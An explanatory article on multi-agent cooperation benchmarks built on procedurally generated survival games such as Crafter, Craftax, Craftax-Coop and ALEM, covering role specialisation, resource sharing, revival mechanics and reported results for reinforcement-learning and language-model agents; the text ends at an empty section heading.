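# Cooperation Benchmarks in Procedurally Generated Survival Games: Roles, Trading and Shared Achievements

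## Survival games as tests for AI agents

In cooperation benchmarks based on survival games, a small team of AI agents must stay alive, gather materials and build tools in a simulated world whose map changes with every game. The benchmarks measure progress by achievements, which are named milestones, such as making a stone sword, that earn reward the first time an agent reaches them in an episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Some agents are neural networks that learned the game by trial, error and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. Others are language models, which read a text description of the scene at each step and respond with an action.

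*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduced Craftax-Coop, a game in which three agents with different abilities pass resources to one another and share all reward. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced ALEM, which builds on Craftax-Coop and adds tasks that several agents have to carry out together. Both benchmarks take most of their rules from the single-player games Crafter and Craftax.

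### An episode of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft and designed for research. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares with grassland, forests, lakes and mountains. The player sees an area of nine by seven squares around itself, with its inventory underneath. At each step it picks one of 17 actions: moving, using whatever is in front of it, sleeping, placing an object or making a tool. An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it, but it still uses up the step.

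The player has levels of health, food, water and rest ("energy" in Craftax), and all but health fall over time. Drinking from a lake restores water, eating a cow or a ripe fruit restores food, and sleeping restores rest. When any of these three reaches zero, health begins to fall. At night, more zombies roam the grassland and the player's view becomes dark and noisy, so a sensible player finds a cave or other shelter before sleeping. Skeletons in the caves shoot arrows. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

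In Crafter, the player collects wood from trees and builds a table. Beside the table it can make a wooden pickaxe, which lets it mine stone and coal, and then a stone pickaxe from wood and stone, which lets it mine iron. With enough stone, it can build a furnace. When the table and furnace are both nearby, the player can turn wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine diamond. It can also make a parallel series of swords, which help in fights. Many of the game's 22 achievements are steps in this sequence, so an agent that never learns to build a table cannot reach most of the rest. Others, such as eating a plant, don't depend on the tools but require patience, since a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to ripen.

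Crafter generates its maps procedurally, so no two episodes have the same one. The program starts from a random number and computes smooth random noise over the grid to place the lakes and mountains, then scatters trees, ores and creatures within those regions. Hafner chose this design because many older test games, including the Atari games that much of the field had relied on, run almost identically each time, so an agent can do well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. A memorised route doesn't work on a new Crafter map, so an agent needs general knowledge that holds across episodes, such as that ores lie in the mountains and that night is dangerous in the open.

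### What Craftax adds

*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a much faster rewrite of Crafter. A standard learning algorithm earned about 90% of the maximum reward in it after a billion training steps. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reached 69.66% of the maximum after only a million steps, while the human experts in Hafner's study averaged 14.3 points out of 22, or 65%. Collecting a diamond, which comes at the end of the tool chain, is harder than these totals suggest. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent trained for 10 billion steps gained almost every achievement in each episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 new episodes.

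Since agents were already scoring close to the maximum in the small game, Matthews and colleagues built a larger one that borrowed from NetHack. In NetHack, the player descends through about fifty randomly generated dungeon floors to fetch an amulet, then climbs back out. People typically need years of practice to finish it. It is a roguelike, a genre with random levels, turn-based movement on a grid and permanent death.

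Craftax has nine floors connected by ladders. The top floor resembles the Crafter world. Below it, in order, are a dungeon, gnomish mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a realm of fire, a realm of ice and a graveyard, where a necromancer sends waves of every earlier enemy at the player. According to *SCALAR* (2026), a player who finds the ladder on the first dungeon floor must also kill eight orcs there before entering the mines. Four floors are dark, so the player must also make and place torches.

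The number of creature types rises from three to 19, and a sword can hurt some lower-floor monsters only if it is enchanted. Players can wear armour, shoot a bow, learn spells from books and spend experience points on strength, dexterity or intelligence. Potions come in six colours, and the game reshuffles their effects every episode, so an agent can learn what each colour does only by drinking it and then has to remember. The tool chain is also longer, ending with diamond pickaxes, swords and armour, although there may be no diamonds on the surface.

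A Craftax episode can last 100,000 steps, and the player has 43 actions. The full listing has 67 achievements (the paper's main text gives 65). Harder achievements earn more points, and an agent can collect at most 226. The game is hard, but one good player can finish it alone. One of its designers, who knew every rule and could pause for as long as he liked before each move, needed about five hours of play before he first completed every achievement in a single run.

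Researchers often describe these games as "open-ended". Tessera and colleagues state that they use the term for games with a large but finite set of goals in procedurally generated worlds. In the stronger sense of the term, an open-ended system keeps producing new goals without limit. A Craftax player can go for armour before the bow or spend the first day on food, but the game has a fixed set of 67 achievements.

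### Why the game runs on a graphics processor

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice, and the original Crafter was slow. Hafner gave each agent one million steps, while Matthews and colleagues allowed one billion. Playing that many steps nonstop at a human pace of five per second would take more than six years.

Usually, a computer's main processor runs the game while a graphics processor (GPU) updates the neural network, and data must move between them. Matthews and colleagues wrote Craftax in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on the GPU, so the game and the learning both run there, with up to 4,096 copies of the game running at once. On one desktop machine, they measured 266,961 steps a second during training, compared with 5,628 for NetHack and 1,580 for Crafter. At those rates, a billion steps take about an hour in Craftax and just over a week in Crafter.

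Procedural generation made this speed harder to achieve. Code that runs in parallel on a GPU cannot easily treat games that have just ended differently from those still going, so a straightforward version would build nine new floors for every copy of the game at every step and discard more than 99% of them. The designers instead built one new world for every sixteen copies and assigned these worlds as games ended, which roughly doubled the speed. Two copies receive the same map only if improbably many games end at once.

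Craftax-Coop, the team version of Craftax, keeps most of its speed. Al Omari and colleagues trained three agents in it for 250 million steps in 52 minutes on a single GPU. At that rate, their full budget of a billion steps takes about three and a half hours, so a university group can repeat an experiment several times to check whether a result was luck. ALEM takes just under two days for a billion steps. Fast simulation helps language models little, because each move requires a new reply from the model. Tessera and colleagues ran the commercial models on only ten worlds per difficulty level because of the cost.

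### How far a single agent gets

Al Omari and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best Craftax agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward. The best results of 2026 are slightly above 20%, and the gain has come mainly from changing what agents train on.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write altered versions of the game as program code. The model receives the agent's success rate on each achievement and writes a practice level to suit, which might include a ready-built furnace and nearby iron. Once the agent can handle that level, the next one removes some of the help. The agent still spends a fifth of its practice in the ordinary game. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) got most of the same benefit without a language model, using hand-written rules that start practice from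 progress the agent has made before. Both teams also trained the same kind of network on the ordinary game alone, for the same two billion steps.

| Training | Average reward (of 226) | Share of maximum | Episodes that reach the gnomish mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice levels by language model (Mitsides and colleagues) | 48.55 | 21.5% | 32% |
| Practice levels by fixed rules (Zhu and colleagues) | 46.70 | 20.7% | 26% |
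| Ordinary game only (Mitsides and colleagues) | 41.59 | 18.4% | 9% |
| Ordinary game only (Zhu and colleagues) | 41.91 | 18.5% | 5% |

The old 18% figure is thus still fair for an agent that simply plays the game. Longer training does not seem to solve the problem. When Matthews and colleagues trained an earlier agent for ten billion steps instead of one billion, its reward barely rose. Such agents die soon after they reach a new floor, so they get almost no practice there.

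All of these scores come from the upper floors. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, about 26 of the 46.7 points came from the 18 achievements in the second difficulty tier, such as entering the dungeon or making iron armour, and no agent unlocked any of the nine hardest. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that no known trained algorithm had gone beyond the first four floors. A team benchmark built on the same foundations is also this difficult, so if three agents score poorly in Craftax-Coop, part of the reason may be that one agent on its own would also have died in the mines.

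### Earlier tests of cooperation

Cooperative AI research had standard tests before researchers began testing cooperation in survival games. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one soldier in a short battle, and much of the skill is in coordinating to shoot at the same enemy. Overcooked puts agents in a cramped kitchen where they pass ingredients and dishes to one another. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints.

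Al Omari and colleagues accept that tests like the StarCraft battles and Hanabi drove much of the progress in learning algorithms. But they object that each one poses a narrow problem over a short span, while a successful run in Craftax takes tens of thousands of steps and mixes exploration, crafting and combat. Tessera and colleagues make the comparison more precise by measuring how much time separates two agents' linked actions. The gap is close to zero in the StarCraft battles and a few steps in Overcooked. They note an exception to these short gaps, a game called Clean Up, in which one agent's work benefits others much later. They object that each older test covers only one part of this range.

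Narrow benchmarks make failures easier to diagnose, an advantage that neither team dwells on in arguing for its own benchmark. Agents that lose at Hanabi probably failed to read each other's hints, whereas a team that does badly in a survival game may have cooperated badly, got lost or starved.

### A team that sees only part of the world

In the team versions, as in Crafter, observation is partial. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, its own inventory, and a few facts about its teammates, such as their health. It cannot tell from its own screen what another agent sees two screens away, and it must remember where it last saw a lake.

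The usual mathematical description of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Al Omari and colleagues write it as ⟨S, A, O, R, T, n⟩:

- n is the number of agents, which is three in Craftax-Coop.
- S is the set of possible states. One state s is a complete account of the world at one step, including every square, every creature and everything the agents carry.
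- A is the set of actions from which each agent chooses.
- T is the transition function. Given a state s and one action from each agent, T(s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the probability of every possible next state.
- O is the observation function, and O(s, i) is the part of state s that agent i sees.
- R is the reward function, which attaches a single number to a state. Every agent receives that same number.

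"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations. The task is to find a rule of behaviour, called a policy, for each agent so that together the policies earn the highest total reward on average. All agents receive the same reward, R, so none can gain at another's expense. The problem is still hard because, with Craftax's 43 actions, three agents have 43³, or 79,507, joint choices at every step, and each agent acts without access to the other two's choices. ALEM uses a more general model in which each agent has its own reward function.

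Al Omari and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, two of which extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that repeatedly adjusts a policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting the size of each change. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent learns from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a second network that estimates how well the game is going from the whole team's observations, while each policy still uses only its own agent's observations. The third algorithm, the parallelised Q-network (PQN), learns to estimate the long-run value of each action from many copies of the game running at once. Value decomposition adapts it to teams by treating the value of a joint action as the sum of the agents' separate values.

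MAPPO and value decomposition use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents may pool information while they learn but must each act on local information alone when they play. Value decomposition makes decentralised execution easy because the joint action with the largest summed value is the one in which every agent picks its own highest-valued action.

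## Sharing a world and needing a partner

Several agents in one survival game may share a world without working as a team. Each gathers its own wood, fights its own zombies and would do about as well if the others were absent. In other games a partner helps, so that an agent reaches an achievement sooner or more often than it would alone. A partner may also be necessary, which means that no sequence of actions by one agent alone can reach the achievement.

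### A test for necessity

We can test whether an achievement requires a partner by removing the partner and checking whether the achievement is still possible. *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) formalizes this test. It defines a planning problem as ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩, where V is the set of variables describing the world, Φ is the set of agents (each with its own list of actions), I is the starting state and G is the goal. The problem is k-agent solvable if some group of k agents from Φ can get from I to G. Cooperation is required if the whole team can solve the problem but no single member can.

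Collecting wood in Craftax does not require cooperation. Any agent can do it alone, so two agents collecting wood in the same forest are only sharing a world.

A strong enemy can make a partner helpful without making one necessary. In Craftax, for example, fire elementals can be killed only with magic or a suitably enchanted sword. A second player could draw some of the attacks or help kill the elemental faster, but a lone player can find a spell book, learn the spell and win.

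In Craftax-Coop, no agent can produce a stone sword alone, however well it plays, because only the Miner can make the pickaxe that mines stone and only the Warrior can make the sword.

The test concerns the rules of the game, not the players' skill. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* usually failed to collect a diamond, but its successes show that a player can collect one without a partner. Strictly, each result holds only for one starting state, and procedural generation creates a new one every episode. If a rule restricts who may make a sword, however, the result is the same on every map.

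Time limits can complicate the test. When one agent can solve a problem, Zhang and Kambhampati treat adding more agents as a matter of efficiency, for example a shorter plan. But if an episode ended before one agent could finish, only the shorter plan would work, and the extra agents would be necessary. This doesn't happen in Craftax, where the step limit leaves ample time for one player to finish.

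Zhang and Kambhampati proved that deciding whether a problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every problem. For Craftax, however, Matthews and colleagues reported a solo run in which the designer completed every achievement, so none of them requires a partner. Adding agents without changing the rules cannot change this, since removing the extra agents restores the original game.

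### What a score means when the partner is optional

How much a score reveals about cooperation depends on whether a partner is necessary or only helpful. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in two Overcooked kitchens, one where neither player can make soup alone and one where either can. They paired human players with four types of agent that other teams had trained to work with unfamiliar partners. They counted how often one player's action enabled a later action by the other, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. A pass counted only if the object ended up in a finished soup and the players weren't just handing it back and forth.

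The correlation between the team's reward and the number of useful passes was 0.81 in the kitchen where a partner was necessary, but 0.19 in the one where a partner was optional. Agents also left 70% to 98% of the passes that people began unanswered when the partner was optional, compared with 37% to 41% when the partner was necessary. When the researchers paired agents with copies of themselves in the kitchen where a partner was optional, pairs of two different types each earned 120 points, but one pair averaged 10.2 useful passes and the other 1.8.

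The correlation is high partly because of the kitchen's layout. Every soup there needs the same few passes, and the best human-agent teams made about one useful pass for every five points they earned. When a task requires a partner, a high score shows that the agents cooperated to some extent, but not that they would cooperate if they had a choice. When the partner is optional, the score alone doesn't show whether they cooperated.

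### More agents in the same Craftax

Before adding roles, Al Omari and colleagues built Craftax-MA, which allows any number of agents and keeps all of Craftax's dynamics. The agents share a world, but no achievement requires a partner. The researchers trained teams of up to four agents with MAPPO to test whether partners help and what changes as a team grows.

Training ran for one billion steps at each team size and was repeated with three seeds (the random numbers from which a run starts). The number of animals and monsters increased with the number of agents to keep the challenge consistent. The score was the average reward per agent, as a share of the 226-point maximum.

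Agents scored below 15%, or about 34 points, at every team size. When they shared all reward, the average score fell as the team grew. When each agent received reward only for its own achievements, team size made less difference, though larger teams still tended to do worse.

Al Omari and colleagues offer two explanations. One is noisy credit. In a team of four with shared reward, much of what an agent receives comes from its teammates' work. If an agent happens to be walking in circles when a teammate makes a pickaxe, training may strengthen that habit. The comparison between reward schemes is good evidence for this, because only the reward changes, not the game or the learning algorithm. But noise from teammates' rewards cannot explain the part of the decline that remains when each agent is rewarded separately.

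They attribute that part to competition for resources. With individual reward, agents in larger teams earned the achievements for collecting food, drink, stone and other materials less often. Competition is plausible for stone, since a block mined by one agent is gone for the others. It is a poor explanation for drink, because drinking doesn't empty a lake. It is also less plausible for food, because the number of animals rose with team size.

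Agents that died sooner or learned more slowly would also have collected less. The researchers added monsters as well as animals, so agents that stayed close together may have met more enemies. Each agent was also learning among teammates whose behaviour kept changing. Training the same teams on maps with proportionally more stone and ore would help separate these causes from competition.

The score is an average per agent, so it also does not show how many different achievements the team reached as a group. Four agents could each score a little less than a lone agent and still reach more different achievements between them.

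### Using another agent's table

Experiments in an earlier game came closer to showing that agents benefit from having others around. Ye and Jaques built the game on the smaller Craftax-Classic and presented it at a 2024 workshop in *An Efficient Open World Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) reported a fuller set of experiments. The agents are self-interested. Each gets one point for each of its own achievements and a small reward or penalty when its health changes. The main experiments used four agents, which learned independently with PPO for 100 million steps.

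A crafting table stays on the map after an agent places it, and any agent can use it. Ye and colleagues recorded who had placed each table and found that less than 10% of table uses were by the agent that had placed the table. If all four agents had used every table equally, the figure would have been 25%. Agents have an incentive to use tables they find because they can save their wood for a pickaxe, and placing more tables after the first earns nothing.

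Agents in the group scored about as well overall as an agent that trained alone, but they were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace and collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the shared tools. They call the result implicit cooperation and say the agents assist one another unknowingly. For example, an agent that places a table for its own use also helps agents that come by later. Partners therefore helped a little in this game, but agents didn't need them because each could build its own table.

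They also tested whether agents learn by watching others, which they call social learning. They first trained expert agents, then placed a new agent among them and trained only the newcomer. Some newcomers could see the experts throughout each episode, some only for the first 50 steps, and some never. The experts that a newcomer could not see were still there and still built tables, so access to tools was the same in every case. The measure of social learning was a "cultural transmission" score:

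CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

Here A_full is the newcomer's average number of achievements when it always saw the experts, A_half is its average when it saw them for 50 steps, A_solo is its average when it never saw them, and E is the experts' average. A positive score means watching the experts helped.

The newcomers averaged 14.44 achievements with the experts always in view, 14.68 with them in view for 50 steps and 15.44 without seeing them. The experts averaged 15.84. The resulting score was −0.056, with a margin of error of 0.083. Ye and colleagues then also trained the newcomers to predict what the agents around them would do, a task that had encouraged social learning in other games. The score was −0.010, again too close to zero to count as an effect.

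This is weaker evidence against social learning than it appears. Newcomers that never saw an expert already came within half an achievement of the experts' level, so there was almost nothing to learn from watching them. Even if watching had closed that gap, the score would have been only about 0.025, well inside the margin of error. A fairer test would use much better experts, or measure how quickly the newcomers improve.

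A further experiment gives a more convincing reason to doubt that these agents gained much from being near one another. Ye and colleagues measured how often the agents were within sight of each other and found that they did not stay together without a bonus for doing so. With the bonus, they stayed together but collected fewer achievements. The researchers suggest that an agent that follows others explores and gathers less, and learns too little from them to make up for it.

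Changing the agents' incentives did not help either. When the agents shared all reward, they stayed closer together but reached fewer achievements. This agrees with the result in Craftax-MA, although the game was smaller and the learning algorithm different. Ye and colleagues also attribute the drop to a noisier signal about which actions led to reward. When they rewarded agents for attacking one another, the agents moved further apart and also achieved less.

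### Language models in search of a diamond

The agents in these two games could not send messages to divide up the work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Decentralized Generative Agents with Adaptive Hierarchical Knowledge Graph for Cooperative Planning*, built a multi-agent version of Crafter in which language-model agents can message one another. All the agents have the same goal, to get a diamond as fast as possible, and the episode ends when any one of them succeeds. They can give one another materials and finished tools. A built-in navigation skill takes them towards a chosen resource, so the model has to plan the work but not steer every move.

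The experiments used teams of one, two and six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each agent had a memory system that recorded its experiences by goal and gave it the requirements for each action. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Team | Messages | Steps to iron pickaxe | Steps to diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 118.8 | 140.0 |
| Two agents | No | 119.6 | 150.4 |
| Two agents | Yes | 112.0 | 121.0 |
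| Six agents | No | 119.2 | 140.6 |
| Six agents | Yes | 81.8 | 85.4 |

Without messages, extra agents brought no gain. Yang and colleagues found that the agents duplicated work and competed for the same materials, such as a piece of wood that only one could get. More agents also had more chances of finding a place with stone, coal, iron and diamonds close together, which seems to have roughly cancelled out the interference in the team of six.

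Partners did help when agents could exchange messages. Yang and colleagues report that two agents needed 63% fewer steps than one, and six agents 74% fewer, but the single agent in that comparison was a simpler one that lacked the memory system and took 335 steps. Compared with a single agent that had the same memory, the reductions were smaller, at 13.6% for two agents and 39% for six.

The 19-step saving for two agents is also uncertain. Individual runs typically varied by 30 steps or more, so ten runs are too few to rule out luck. The saving for six agents, nearly 55 steps, is much too large to be luck.

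Part of the difference came at the end of the task. After making the iron pickaxe, a single agent needed another 21 steps to get the diamond, as did six agents without messages. Six agents with messages needed fewer than four, probably because one of them was often already close to a diamond when the pickaxe was ready.

The message system puts the agents in a fixed order. Each agent helps the leader and the agent before it. The leader makes tools and hands them out, while the last agent eventually goes to look for a diamond. The experiment therefore shows that messages and a ready-made division of labour work well together, but not how much the agents would have achieved with messages alone.

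The team of six finished sooner than the agent working alone but took more actions, about 512 in total over 85 steps compared with 140. The lone agent still got its diamond, so a partner in this game is helpful but not necessary.

### How the rules can make a partner necessary

In all three games, designers added agents without removing anything that one agent could do alone. Zhang and Kambhampati identify what would make a partner necessary. The simplest cause is a difference in abilities. If one robot carries a camera and another carries a tool for analysing rocks, a mission that needs both instruments needs both robots.

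To check whether differences in ability are the only reason an agent needs a partner, they imagine a "super agent" with the abilities of the whole team. If the super agent could reach the goal alone, the need for a partner comes from how the designer distributed the abilities. Craftax-Coop's roles create this kind of need, because an agent with the abilities of all three roles would be much like an ordinary Craftax player, who can finish the game alone.

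Identical agents can need one another too. In Zhang and Kambhampati's example, two agents have to move a diamond from the room they are in to the room next door. Lifting the diamond locks the door, and only a switch in the other room unlocks it. A lone agent is trapped once it lifts the diamond, because of a circular dependency in which it needs the switch to open the door and the open door to reach the switch. With two agents, one can go next door before the other lifts the diamond, and then press the switch.

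Zhang and Kambhampati proved that any single agent can do whatever the team can if all agents have the same abilities, there is no such loop, and nothing else, such as a one-way road, blocks the way from one state to another. Their proof assumes that agents act one at a time. They note that allowing simultaneous actions can only add cases where cooperation is required, and later designers have used this. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) includes multi-agent Crafter tasks that need several participants, and some tasks in Tessera and colleagues' ALEM succeed only if several agents act in the same step. A single agent would fail at these tasks even if it had every ability in the game, because it can take only one action per step.

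## How roles restrict what each agent can do

Craftax-Coop makes partners necessary by giving agents different abilities, which is the simplest way that Zhang and Kambhampati describe. Each of its three agents has one role (Miner, Forager or Warrior), and Al Omari and colleagues reserve certain actions for each role. This is hard specialisation, meaning that an agent cannot perform an action reserved for another role.

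| Who | Can do | Advantage over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Miner | Make pickaxes, make and place torches, place stone | None beyond these actions |
| Only the Forager | Hunt animals for food, take water from lakes and fountains, plant and harvest crops | Stores more food and water |
| Only the Warrior | Make swords of stone or better, collect bows, make arrows | Deals double base damage |
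| All three | Move, fight, sleep, use enchantments, raise their strength, dexterity and intelligence, revive a teammate | None |

The Miner controls the supply of stone and ore because it controls the pickaxes. Agents can give one another raw materials, food and water but not tools, so a Warrior that wants stone has to ask for stone rather than a pickaxe.

The roles also lower the maximum score. Three agents in Craftax-MA could earn 678 points in total, or 226 each, while the team maximum in Craftax-Coop is 581. The 97-point difference is probably due to rewards that agents can no longer earn outside their roles. For example, only the Miner can now collect the reward for making a stone pickaxe.

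### Who depends on whom

The Miner and the Warrior depend on the Forager for survival because they cannot refill their own food or water. An agent starts with nine points of each and loses one of each roughly every 20 to 30 steps, according to the instructions Tessera and colleagues give to language models playing ALEM. At that rate, a Miner that receives nothing runs out after about 180 to 270 steps, so the Forager has to supply both teammates repeatedly.

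The Forager and the Warrior need the Miner for the stone and ore used in armour, furnaces and every sword above the wooden one. They also need it for light on the dark floors and for safe sleep, since only the Miner can place the stones that close off a shelter. Every agent has to sleep eventually, and in ALEM a sleeping agent takes 2.5 times the normal damage. The Miner needs no materials from the other two. As long as the Forager keeps it supplied, it can chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe and then make better ones, up to diamond, with what it digs out.

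The team depends less on the Warrior. Without one, nobody can make a stone sword or an arrow, so the team cannot earn those achievements. But the other two can still fight with wooden swords and use enchantments, so many fights would be slower and more dangerous but still possible. The Forager depends least on its teammates for survival. It can feed itself on the surface as long as it avoids being killed, although it would not get far underground without torches.

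Al Omari and colleagues watched episodes played by fully trained agents and found that most of the agents died of thirst and hunger. They did not report a count, but the observation suggests that trained teams fail most often at getting the food and water that all three agents need to survive.

### When the Forager dies

Suppose an arrow kills the Forager while the Miner and the Warrior are mining some distance away. The game now ignores the Forager's actions, so the Forager can no longer fetch water or answer a request. The other two have only the food and water they already hold, which will last 180 to 270 steps if full and much less otherwise.

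Any agent can revive a dead teammate by walking up to it and using "Do", the same action that chops trees and strikes enemies. Each agent can see its teammates' health and the direction of any teammate that is off screen, so if the Forager dies, the survivors can tell and know which way to walk. The revived Forager keeps its inventory and has one point of health. The episode ends only when all three agents are dead, so a single survivor can revive both teammates.

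A revived agent can easily die again. Almost any blow will kill it, and whatever killed it the first time may still be nearby. If it died of thirst, it probably still has no water and must reach a lake before it next loses health. The rescuer could also kill it by repeating the "Do" action, which in ALEM revives a dead teammate but can injure a living one.

The team can therefore survive the Forager's death if someone reaches the body in time. Reviving the Miner or the Warrior is less urgent, because a team can live a long time without new pickaxes or swords. Revival protects a team better against monsters than against hunger. A monster often kills one agent and leaves two that can help, whereas the Miner and the Warrior both rely on the Forager and tend to run short of food at the same time. If the Forager is already dead, both may die soon after, which ends the episode.

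ALEM has the same revival action. Tessera and colleagues counted an average of 6.9 revivals per evaluation for teams of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.4 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A team that loses fewer agents has fewer to revive, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.4 was less helpful. Dead agents can still send messages. In one game, a dead Gemini Warrior warned the Miner that it had one point of health left and told it to drink a potion and block an orc with stone.

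### Soft specialisation in ALEM

ALEM keeps the three roles but replaces the ban with a risk of failure. Any agent can attempt any action that belongs to a role. The chance of success, η, depends on who is trying:

- η = 1 for the specialist
- η = 1 − α for anyone else

α is ALEM's difficulty setting, a number between 0 and 1, and raising it also makes joint tasks harder. Any agent could perform the reserved actions as reliably as the specialist if α were 0, while only the specialist could perform them if α were 1, as in Craftax-Coop. The reserved actions are similar to those in Craftax-Coop, but in ALEM the Warrior also specialises in enchanting swords and bows. Any agent can place tables and furnaces or make wooden swords and armour without a role penalty.

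If each attempt is an independent draw, a non-specialist needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, and its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − αⁿ. The three standard settings then give these figures:

| Setting | α | Chance per attempt | Average attempts needed | Chance of success within ten attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 70% | 1.4 | Over 99.9% | 3 |
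| Medium | 0.6 | 40% | 2.5 | 99.4% | 6 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 65% | 29 |

Being in the wrong role hinders an agent only slightly on Easy, but on Hard about one in three non-specialists would still not have succeeded after ten attempts, and one in eight after twenty.

The language models are told that these penalties exist, but their instructions list all three success rates without identifying the one that applies in the current game. In one game on Hard, a Gemini Warrior with a 90% chance of failing to make a pickaxe wrote that the attempt might fail "40% or whatever the config is" and planned to keep trying.

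### What persistence can replace

How much a role matters in ALEM depends on how often an agent needs the restricted action. Making a pickaxe is restricted for a Warrior, but mining with one is not, and a pickaxe lasts. On Hard, a Warrior needs about ten attempts to make each pickaxe (wooden, stone and iron), or about 30 steps in an episode that can last 10,000. Afterwards, it can mine its own iron and diamonds. The same applies to a Miner that wants a stone sword.

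Water is different because an agent needs it throughout the game. If a successful drink restores one point, a Warrior beside a lake on Hard would spend between a third and half of its time drinking (about ten of every 20 to 30 steps), compared with 5% to 7% on Easy. It would also have to eat. A non-Forager on Hard could therefore keep itself alive for a while but would get little else done. If the Forager died, the survivors would have more time to reach its body than they do in Craftax-Coop.

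Retrying also works poorly in an emergency. An agent sealing itself in before sleeping has time to try ten times to place a stone, but it probably doesn't if an orc is standing next to it.

These estimates count only time. Tessera and colleagues do not specify whether failed attempts also use up materials. They describe a refund for tasks that one agent starts and another fails to finish in time, but this rule does not cover ordinary crafting. One Gemini Warrior reported that its attempt to craft a wooden pickaxe had failed and tried again on the same turn. It must still have had wood, but it may have collected more than one piece.

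Whether failed attempts use up materials matters most for advanced tools. An iron pickaxe takes one unit each of wood, stone, iron and coal. If every attempt used them up, a non-specialist on Hard, such as the Warrior, would need about ten of each, and iron and coal are much harder to find than trees. Asking the Miner for ore would then make far more sense than making another pickaxe. If failed attempts don't use up materials, the Warrior loses only about ten steps.

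Under soft specialisation, therefore, all the role restrictions only make tasks take longer, and may use more materials, as long as α is below 1. Agents still need each other in two cases. A dead agent always needs another agent to revive it, and some of ALEM's joint tasks fail unless several agents act in the same step. A Miner also cannot gain the Warrior's double damage or the Forager's larger stores by persisting, but a team can do without these advantages.

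### Assigned and chosen divisions of labour

Hard roles guarantee that agents depend on one another, as with the stone sword in Craftax-Coop. But the designers decide in advance who mines, who gathers food and who makes weapons, so the team doesn't have to work out a division of labour, which is a large part of cooperation in most human teams. The team still has to find resources and deliver them on time.

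Tessera and colleagues chose soft roles to reward a good allocation of work while leaving agents free to adapt. If the Miner is dead or far away, the Warrior can make a pickaxe, and the team has to judge whether that is better than waiting. ALEM assigns each agent a speciality, and the language models' instructions list what every role does best, so agents do not have to discover who is good at what, though they still have to decide when to depart from this plan.

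The weakness of soft roles is that doing a job alone may take fewer steps than cooperating. A thirsty Warrior standing beside a lake on Easy needs 1.4 attempts on average to drink. Getting water from the Forager takes at least two steps, one for the Warrior to ask and one for the Forager to give, so asking is no faster. On Medium, drinking takes 2.5 attempts on average, so the two options take about the same time. Asking clearly saves time only on Hard. A Warrior far from water has more reason to ask, but mainly because of the distance rather than the roles.

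The scripted team that Tessera and colleagues wrote as a comparison shows how a capable player might treat soft roles. A single program sees the whole map and controls all three agents. One of its priorities is to equip every agent with a stone pickaxe and a stone sword before leaving the surface, so it does not rely on the Miner alone to mine or on the Warrior alone to carry a good weapon. This takes about six attempts outside the agents' roles on Easy and about 40 on Hard, where the Forager makes 20 and the other two make ten each.

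Measurements of how much soft roles change play are inconclusive. Tessera and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 4 31B model in versions of the game with and without soft roles. It scored 11.4% on ordinary achievements with several agents and no roles, and 10.1% after soft roles were added. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment tested only one model.

They also measured how far information about teammates helped to predict trained agents' actions. The index rose from 0.314 without roles to 0.384 with soft roles, but the soft-role figure had a standard deviation of 0.125 across training runs. The experiment was too noisy to show whether soft roles make agents pay more attention to one another.

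Agents can be free to choose their roles and still depend strictly on one another. *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO* describes a research platform that simulates populations from tens of agents to more than a thousand. It has eight professions, and each produces items that other professions need and cannot make, so an agent must trade whichever profession it takes up. The designers hope that agents will learn to choose a long-term strategy that fills a gap left by others. This combines the strict dependence of Craftax-Coop with a free choice of profession, whereas ALEM's agents can work outside their speciality but cannot change it. Free choice would be riskier in a team of three, where everyone might starve if nobody chose to be the Forager.

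More specialisation is not always better. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues note in *A Normative Account of Specialization* that people and AI agents often adopt specialised roles, but that what determines the best degree of specialisation is still poorly understood. An agent that steps outside its role may be ignoring its teammates, or it may have correctly judged that the nearest specialist is too far away.

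### How often agents work outside their roles

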